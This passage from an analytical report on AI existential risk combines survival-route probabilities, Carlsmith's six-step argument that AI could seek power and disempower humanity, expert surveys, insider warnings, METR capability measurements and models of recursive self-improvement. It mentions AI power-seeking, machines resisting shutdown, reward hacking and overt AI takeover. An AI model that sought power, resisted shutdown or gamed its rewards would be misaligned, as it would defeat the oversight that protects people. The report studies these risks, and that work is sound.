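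Oversight, the detection and disabling of harmful systems, has to be ready by the same point and then keep working for as long as dangerous systems exist. Here the difficulty is the reliability it would need, since every safeguard relies on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch. If each year carries an independent probability r of disaster, the probability of at least one disaster in n years is

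1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 0.1% a year, the total risk over a thousand years is about 63%. The natural reply is that r will fall, because better AI can also build better safeguards. If the risk were 1% in the first century and halved in every century after that, the total would never exceed 2%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt the risk would fall this steadily, because they expect new capabilities to sometimes arrive before anyone has safeguards for them. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that oversight could protect people forever, but a weaker reason to expect it to fail in the next few decades, when it may only have to last until researchers find something better.

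The philosopher Leonard Dung proposed another route to survival, in which aligned AIs keep misaligned ones in check, and Cappelen and colleagues were happy to add it. This route still depends on people aligning some powerful systems in time.

### How the probabilities combine

Let F₁ to F₄ stand for the failure of the technical stall, the ban, alignment and oversight. Then

P(destruction) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁, F₂) × P(F₄ | F₁, F₂, F₃)

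where the bar means "given that". If every factor is 50%, the result is 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues think it is hard to get the figure much lower without great confidence in at least one route. Suppose someone gives a stall or a ban a combined chance of 80%. That leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep the overall risk below 5%, this person has to believe that alignment or oversight would then succeed at least 75% of the time.

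Estimating each factor as if it were independent of the others can easily lead to errors, because a race between companies or countries could make several routes fail together. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that striving to reach human-level AI first risks a race to the bottom in safety practices and regulation. The pressure that prevents a ban would then also weaken alignment and oversight.

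Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance of an intense race. Suppose also that the ban, alignment and oversight each have an 80% chance of failing if there is a race and a 20% chance if there isn't. Each then has a 50% chance of failing overall. The technical stall in this example also has a 50% chance of failing, whether or not there is a race.

| | With a race | Without a race | Overall |
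|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that any one of the three fails | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that all three fail | 51.2% | 0.8% | 26% |
| Chance of destruction, with a 50% chance of a technical stall | 25.6% | 0.4% | 13% |

The shared cause doubles the risk from 6.25% to 13%, although each route on its own is no more likely to fail than before. The formula gives the same answer if it uses each route's chance of failure given that the earlier routes have failed. Once a ban has failed, a race is probably under way, so the chance that alignment fails rises from 50% to 68%. If alignment fails too, the chance that oversight fails rises to about 76%. With these numbers, whether there is a race matters far more than a moderate improvement in any one route. A race isn't inevitable, though. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

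Success on one route can also make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safeguard that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans the research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same safeguard and destroys humanity. They recommend making better use of accidents that happen, but not causing them.

### Counting the steps to disaster

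Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, approached the problem from the other side and listed what would have to happen for things to go wrong. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave each of six steps a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power: 65%.
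2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause damage of, say, more than $1 trillion: 65%.
5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss destroys humanity's long-term potential: 95%.

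Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps gives about 5%. Fairly small changes would double that figure, such as setting the first five probabilities to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note putting his estimate above 10%.

Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he called the number much too low. Critics often accuse such estimates of the multi-stage fallacy, and *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* makes this charge against a more recent five-stage calculation. People are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so each extra step lowers the product of the probabilities. They also tend to judge later steps from the present instead of assuming the earlier steps have happened. Disaster also might not require every step, since one reckless developer could build a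 dangerous system even if most companies had little reason to.

Carlsmith knew about this problem, so he made each probability conditional on the steps before it and wrote an appendix on the pitfalls of long arguments. These precautions help, but his estimate still leaves out disasters that skip one of his steps. The survival calculation has the opposite weakness, since it may leave out ways to survive. Dung suggested treating the survival calculation as an upper bound on the risk and direct estimates such as Carlsmith's as a lower bound. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle, though they doubt that they have missed much. Dung's suggestion seems sensible, but the bounds are only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate them, and they are hard to compare because Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070 while the survival calculation covers a few thousand years.

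Vredenburgh (2025) writes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* that debates about AI usually assume humanity will survive and ask what might go wrong, whereas the survival stories assume destruction and ask what might prevent it. Assuming destruction puts the burden of proof on optimists, but neither assumption is evidence about which outcome is more likely.

Other critics object that the numbers make guesses look precise. Someone who gives each survival route a 90% chance gets a risk of 0.01%, while someone who gives each a 10% chance gets about 66%, which is 6,561 times as high. No experiment can determine who is right. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* recommends using probability as a tool for discussing ideas, rather than dwelling on whether someone's final number is correct.

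Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, sent to reviewers of Carlsmith's work, argues that even rough probabilities are better than words like "plausible" or "significant risk". This is right, because two people can both say "significant" when one means 2% and the other 60%. Carlsmith called his own estimate highly unstable. It is better to use such numbers to find out which assumptions people disagree about than to quote their product as a forecast.

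### Whether alignment would be enough

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment does not justify the hopes many people place in it. He argues that it has no clear definition, because human values conflict with one another and change over time, partly under the influence of AI itself. He also argues that there is no general guarantee of alignment even for a precisely defined target, and that a society full of aligned systems could still go badly wrong.

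Großmann's case against a general guarantee of safety draws on computer science. No procedure can decide, for every sufficiently expressive program, whether it will cause harm. Even for simpler neural networks, checking basic properties can take an impractical amount of computation. But these results concern the worst case. No program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. Developers could likewise choose designs that are easier to check. He accepts that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. The results therefore rule out a method for checking the safety of every possible system, but they don't show that safe systems are impossible.

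He also argues against settling for alignment that is merely good enough, because a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion. The arithmetic is right, but people can recover from most failures. The argument is much stronger if many copies of a model fail together, or if a single failure is irreversible.

Cappelen and colleagues give the best reply to the point about definitions, which is that survival requires only that AI lack any reason to destroy humanity, not that it embody human values. People who disagree about almost everything else can agree on that. Großmann considers a similar objection, that alignment is meant to prevent only catastrophes, and answers that nobody can identify every catastrophic risk in advance. His answer shows that developers cannot write a complete list of dangerous actions to forbid, but a system with no inclination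 to take over doesn't need such a list to refrain from doing so.

Großmann's claim that alignment is insufficient holds up better. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Organisations made up of several such models achieved business goals more effectively than single models, but did worse on ethical criteria. He concedes that neither this study nor similar ones show that the individual models were perfectly aligned to begin with. The general point is still plausible. If a million assistants each help their user send one more official complaint, the office that handles complaints could collapse even though every assistant is doing what its user wants.

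Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two ways catastrophe might come about. One is an overt AI takeover. In the other, smaller harms accumulate and erode economic and political structures until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Aligning individual systems would reduce the risk of a takeover but might do little to stop this erosion. Großmann therefore wants society to invest in resilience now and keep monitoring the effects of AI after its release, rather than wait for a solution to alignment that may never come.

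Gradual harm also makes it harder to know when time is running out. Vredenburgh worries that precaution will fail because no single year of AI development looks dangerous enough to justify stopping. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political problem, but reply that each year of development makes the next more likely, as society comes to depend on AI. A government deciding whether to allow one more year should therefore include some of the risk from later years.

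## What researchers' awareness of the risk shows

A ban, alignment and oversight all require people to act before a deadline. A common reason to expect they will is that the people who build AI understand it better than anyone else. The psychologist Steven Pinker gives a well-known version of this argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He finds it hard to believe that humans could be brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI yet stupid enough to give it control of the world without testing how it works. In his view, AI is like other technologies, which engineers test before use and keep adjusting for safety.

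Engineers usually know the weaknesses of their own machines better than outside critics do, and they are often the first to notice when something goes wrong. They also have a strong reason to care about the risk of extinction, since they would die along with everyone else.

In a 2016 article for MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. He based this on a survey that asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Of 193 fellows, 80 replied. None said within ten years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, and 25% said never.

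Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had taken the survey and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni was counting someone prominent for warning about AI's dangers as evidence that experts weren't worried. Etzioni's argument also fits badly with Pinker's, since it is unclear why experts who see no threat would take the precautions Pinker expects of them.

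In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell also answers that experts can be badly wrong about their own subject. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as moonshine, and within about a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell further argues that AI's standard method is itself the problem. Engineers give a machine an objective and make the machine as good as possible at achieving it, so if the objective is wrong, more skilful engineers will build a more dangerous machine.

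The claim that researchers "know about the danger" could mean that they have heard of it, agree it is serious, know how to remove it, or are free to do what is needed. All four must be true for the claim to be reassuring.

### Hearing of the risk

For *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with AI safety ideas. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main steps in the argument for danger. Those least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned.

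Field's survey suggests that an expert on AI is not automatically an expert on its dangers. Someone can spend a career making image recognition more accurate without needing to ask what a much more capable system would do. Some sceptics might change their minds if they read more, but a lack of reading may not explain their scepticism. People who are already worried are more likely to look up the arguments, and an expert can see why a machine might resist shutdown without knowing the technical term.

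### How many think it is serious

The research group AI Impacts has run four rounds of surveys of AI researchers since 2016, all led by Katja Grace. In the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the surveys are.

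AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. It asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, which is very close to what catastrophe means here.

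| | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Researchers in the sample | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median estimate of the chance of catastrophe | 5% | 10% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 38–51% | 51% |

In 2024 the average estimate was about 18%, well above the median, because some researchers gave very high figures. About a quarter put the chance at 25% or more. The median doubled between the two rounds, but different people may have replied, so this does not prove that researchers changed their minds.

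Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association whose fellows Etzioni surveyed, declined an invitation to the 2023 round. He explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he thought many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. Someone who has never thought about extinction may well write down 5% or 10% just because they were asked for a number.

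The low response rate is a separate problem. One commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who were not very concerned about the risks might not have opened the survey. In 2024, 1,489 people answered the questions about catastrophe, and about 760 of them (51%) gave a probability of at least 10%. If the researchers who did not answer were only half as likely to give such a high figure, the share among everyone invited would be roughly 27%. In 2023 most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can check directly how worried the people who did not respond were.

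Even if only 27% of experts thought their own field had at least a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, that would be a lot. But fear of catastrophe doesn't dominate the profession. In the 2024 round, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which just 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The samples and methods differ, so the results don't contradict each other. But someone who firmly believed in a 10% chance of extinction would probably mention it, so some of the estimates may not be beliefs that people act on.

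Later surveys are smaller. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in late 2025 in which 272 international experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if things went on as usual. The study's threshold for catastrophe was much lower than this report's and included financial losses of more than $100 billion. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers. As Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports, about 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible. Almost half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

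Researchers who agree that there is a risk still disagree about what to do about it. In 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Of those who responded, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one, and 34% a slower one. Support for a much slower pace had grown from 5% to 9%.

### Why informed people still disagree

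*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that the sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments, and that spreading awareness would settle the matter. The researchers studied interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers, and used several language models to break each guest's reasoning into premises. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

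On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and in 82% of the 9,182 pairs, one person could not hold both. They then looked for the root of each conflict, a disagreement that did not depend on any other. Claims about current facts made up about 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. Claims about causes and forecasts made up two-thirds of the root disagreements.

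Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can never be reliably controlled, agrees with Yann LeCun about the current state of AI, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capability will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and about whether many good AIs could make failures recoverable.

The people in this study talk about AI for hours in public, so they are not typical, and what they say on a podcast may differ from what they think. Still, the study fits with Field's if many ordinary researchers have not looked into the arguments, while the best-known sceptics have and were unconvinced. Greater awareness might then worry ordinary researchers without persuading the sceptics. Persuading them would take evidence about how AI develops, and some of that evidence may arrive late.

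### Knowing how to remove it

Researchers know how to fix some faults in today's models. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, for example, inoculation prompting largely stopped reward hacking from leading to wider misalignment. But nobody has shown that such methods would work on a superintelligence, and some of the people who work most closely on the problem give alarming odds of catastrophe.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has released 12 of them. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at roughly 50%, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. A Google DeepMind researcher put it at at least 10%, which he called absurdly high.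 Palisade admits that the sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety staff are overrepresented.

A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance has presumably already allowed for what the field will do to prevent it, so researchers' awareness of the danger is little reason to lower that figure. An optimist could object that people forget to allow for future work when a danger is vivid in their minds, but people who do safety research for a living seem less likely than outsiders to forget it.

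Geoffrey Hinton has also said that he knows of no solution. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him telling a 2026 conference in Geneva that people are building superintelligent AI without knowing whether they can coexist with it. Asked about a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, he called it "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. This uncertainty applies equally to low and high estimates.

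A problem that nobody can solve today may be solved later, especially if enough people work on it. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 72% of researchers wanted more safety research. Despite this support, the safety field was small until recently.

### People and money

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related subjects such as policy. For comparison, AI Impacts found almost 20,000 researchers to invite to a survey from one year of papers in six AI venues. Any count of safety researchers depends on what qualifies as safety work. Someone who makes a chatbot more reliable may reduce some risks without appearing in McAleese's figures. Companies also do not always publish the size of their safety teams.

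Published papers suggest a similar proportion. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022. The number of safety papers roughly quadrupled over that period, but the rest of the field also grew quickly.

The difference in money is even larger. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research. At the end of March, OpenAI announced it was raising $40 billion, a thousand times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a company spends most of its money on chips and serving customers, and some on safety. Even so, a company raising that much could easily pay for much more safety research if it chose to.

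The field is not necessarily too small, since a few people with a good idea can achieve more than thousands without one, and money cannot buy ideas directly. But testing an idea on the most capable models takes computing power, which the companies control. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed and that safety had come second to new products. OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining members. Leike knew about the danger and had an official mandate to work on it, but he still could not get what he thought the work required.

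### Being free to act

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governing bodies such as regulators. Within a company, though, a researcher who sees a problem can usually only try to persuade the people in charge.

In July 2026, researchers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,250 people had signed it by the time Information Age covered it in *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*. The signatories included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, among them Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division. They wrote that the world might need more time to deal with emerging risks, and they asked for a way to deliberately slow all frontier AI development. They said the technical and governance tools to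 do this were lacking.

Two months later Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who try to sound sensible in the press express fear in private. International Business Times reports that he thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes, while those at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first".

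This is only one person's account. AI Impacts' survey does little to test his claim, because the leading companies now publish less in the venues it draws on, so its sample probably contains too few of their people. But other insiders supported him. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that he also said the risk from present models is low. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed with Coxon that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human ratings, saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control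 "in the very near term", according to Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

Some people suspect that such warnings are marketing, since saying a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. This is a good reason to check what employees say against other evidence. But marketing is a less convincing explanation when people resign and accuse their former employers of recklessness, because such accusations seem unlikely to help sell a product.

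People who recognize this risk may keep building AI because they think their own work reduces it. The Google DeepMind researcher who gave odds of at least 10% told Palisade that he would leave if he did not think his work directly reduced the risk. A company can reason similarly. Suppose its leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if they stop and less careful rivals carry on, but at 15% if they stay in the race and do more for safety. They will then continue despite the 15% risk. If every company stopped, the risk might be 2%, but no single company can bring that about.

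The reasoning is valid if the numbers are right, but it is easy to abuse. Every company can believe that it is the careful one, and they can't all be correct. An extra competitor may also make the others hurry, which raises the risk for everyone. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, said that no one company or country can solve the problem in isolation. Irving partly disagrees. According to SMARTmania, he thinks that the companies exaggerate how much of this is a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. He may well be right that they could, but their executives make that decision, and an employee who fails to persuade them can do little more than resign, as Coxon did.

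## How much time there may be

A company that changes course has to do so before anyone builds a system so capable that people can no longer repair a failure of safeguards. Nobody knows what level of capability that is, and it may not be one of the milestones that people usually forecast.

Human-level AI could come before or after the point at which catastrophe can no longer be prevented. A system that matched people at every task might still be easy to shut down if it ran in one closely watched data centre. A system with large gaps in its abilities might already be past that point if millions of copies ran power grids and banks. Product launches are an even poorer guide to the timing, because companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training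 between July and October 2026 and were behind Anthropic's recent progress.

How soon the deadline comes is separate from how suddenly it comes. Suppose that, at the pace of 2025, it would take two years to get from systems that misbehave in alarming but repairable ways to systems past the point of no return. Progress twice as fast would shorten that to one year, and progress ten times as fast would shorten it to about ten weeks. A sudden arrival in 2045 could therefore leave less time to react to the first serious failures than a gradual arrival in 2032, though it would leave much more time for research beforehand. A safeguard that takes three years to develop must be started at least three years before the deadline, so the last chance to start it may pass well before anything dangerous exists.

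### The length of tasks AI can finish

The best-known measure of capability growth comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Its researchers give the models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and measure or estimate how long each one takes a skilled person. They then fit a curve to each model's results, which in simplified form is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

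Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs for the task, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, and if s is 1 it is exactly a quarter of h. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person eight hours, however long the model itself spends on them.

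METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's early 2026 revision, put the newer rate at tenfold a year. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of spending on computing power. This is reasonable, since spending on a training method that starts small can grow faster than the total budget only for a while.

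The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, was published on 20 November, with much longer tasks than before. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling every 3.6 months. This is still a tenfold increase each year. If that pace continued, models would be able to finish tasks that take a person a working year by the summer of 2028, about 20 months later. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, they would get there in early 2030.

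These dates are rough estimates. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March she thought this was far too low, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. But Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test set then contained few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long those take humans instead of measuring it. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, going from the lower figure to the higher one would take more than a year.

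A program can also usually check the answers to these tasks. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so progress on them may be weak evidence of progress on work where success is hard to define or slow to appear, such as choosing a research direction. METR's update tested models on some of this other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

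A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score. The research organisation Epoch AI, which runs the index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version, the rise has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. A five-point rise roughly corresponds to a doubling of the 80% time horizon, so these rates imply one doubling every 4.3 and 3.7 months, close to METR's own figures. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the five-point rule comes from the models that METR tested.

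### How much AI is speeding up AI research

In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems build their own more capable successors without any human involvement. Today's AI companies are nowhere near that, but AI already does a good deal of their research work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the most detailed public figures. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

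People still supply most of the ideas. According to iXBT, OpenAI's post-training and safety specialists credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Some in pretraining said they had developed solutions jointly with an AI agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still the better judge of which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

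It is harder to say how much this speeds up progress as a whole. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying the question, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. They published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

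METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that is right, Anthropic would now be moving at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without help from AI.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees claimed far more, saying that its best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. But even if the employees were right, progress need not be 12 times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor of 12 and leaves the rest alone. The overall speed is then

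1 / ((1 − f) + f/12)

Overall speed doubles when f, the share of the work that AI does, is about 55%. If AI did that share instantly, overall speed would reach only 2.2 times the original, because people would still do the other 45% at their usual pace. Further acceleration therefore depends much more on AI taking over the remaining work than on AI doing its current share faster. If the remaining work is mostly judgement, METR's results on designing evaluations suggest that AI will not take it over easily.

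The estimate of a doubling could be too high for other reasons. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that different ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR concedes that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is Anthropic catching up. OpenAI's figure of 16.4 points a year is only about 17% above Epoch's 14, which also suggests that the industry has sped up less than Anthropic. However, METR thinks it may have underweighted signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

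Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing it would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a fair point, but the people who would have to act on the estimate must then trust METR's judgement. The wording of public statements can also hide how close a figure is to a threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

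Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds meant to show when AI research by AI becomes dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it has released at that level.

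### What happens if the process feeds on itself

If AI is used to improve AI, progress could keep accelerating or it could slow down, depending on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Let A be the level of AI software. Suppose that AI does the research, that the amount of useful research labour is proportional to A, and that each improvement gets harder as A rises. The parameter β measures how much harder. The proportional growth rate of A is then

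(1/A) × dA/dt = k × A × A^(−β) = k × A^(1−β)

where k is a constant. Solving this for the time it takes A to double shows that each doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before.

If β is 0.8, that factor is about 0.87, so each doubling takes 87% as long as the last. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite period, 7.7 times the length of the first doubling. If β is 1.25, the factor is about 1.19, so each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, and AI keeps improving but more and more slowly. The dividing line is β = 1, where every doubling takes the same time. In terms of Bostrom's equation, difficulty that rises in proportion to intelligence corresponds to a β of 2, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

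Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes six months:

| β | Time for the first two doublings | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 13 months | 29 months | 12.3 years |

After ten doublings, the software is about a thousand times better on the measure used for A. The three cases differ enormously by then, but over the first two doublings they differ by only about a month either way, which is too little for a measurement as rough as METR's to detect. If β is below 1, clear evidence of this would arrive only after much of the time had gone.

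The most important thing the model leaves out is computing power. Researchers have to test ideas by running experiments, and a million brilliant AI researchers would still have to share the same chips. One way to include this is to assume that research output depends on labour and on computing power for experiments, each raised to the power one half. If the stock of chips stays fixed while AI labour grows, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(0.5−β). With β at 0.8, which produced an explosion in the first model, growth now slows, and each doubling takes 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as long as the last.

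Assuming a fixed supply of chips may be too pessimistic about the pace of progress, because companies keep buying more chips and better software lets the same chips run more experiments. Large training runs are another limit because they take months however clever the researchers are, though AI might find ways to learn more from small runs. METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months. It said it was not confident in this conclusion and that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

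The model also assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, as they do now, better AI increases only part of the research effort, so the loop is weaker than the equation implies.

Anthropic's doubled pace shows that AI is probably speeding up AI research, which is necessary for the loop to run away but not sufficient. The loop sustains itself only if better software keeps raising the rate of progress without ever larger amounts of money and labour from outside. At present those amounts are growing very fast. iXBT reports that the work OpenAI's agents do for each researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days of computer time per day. In October the median researcher used agents worth about $2,400 a day at list prices. Unless prices fell, another elevenfold increase would cost roughly $26,000 a day for each researcher, and one more would cost nearly $300,000. Prices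 may well fall, but part of the recent acceleration is a one-off gain from putting agents to work, and it could fade once nearly everyone is using as many as they can afford.

### Benchmarks and real work

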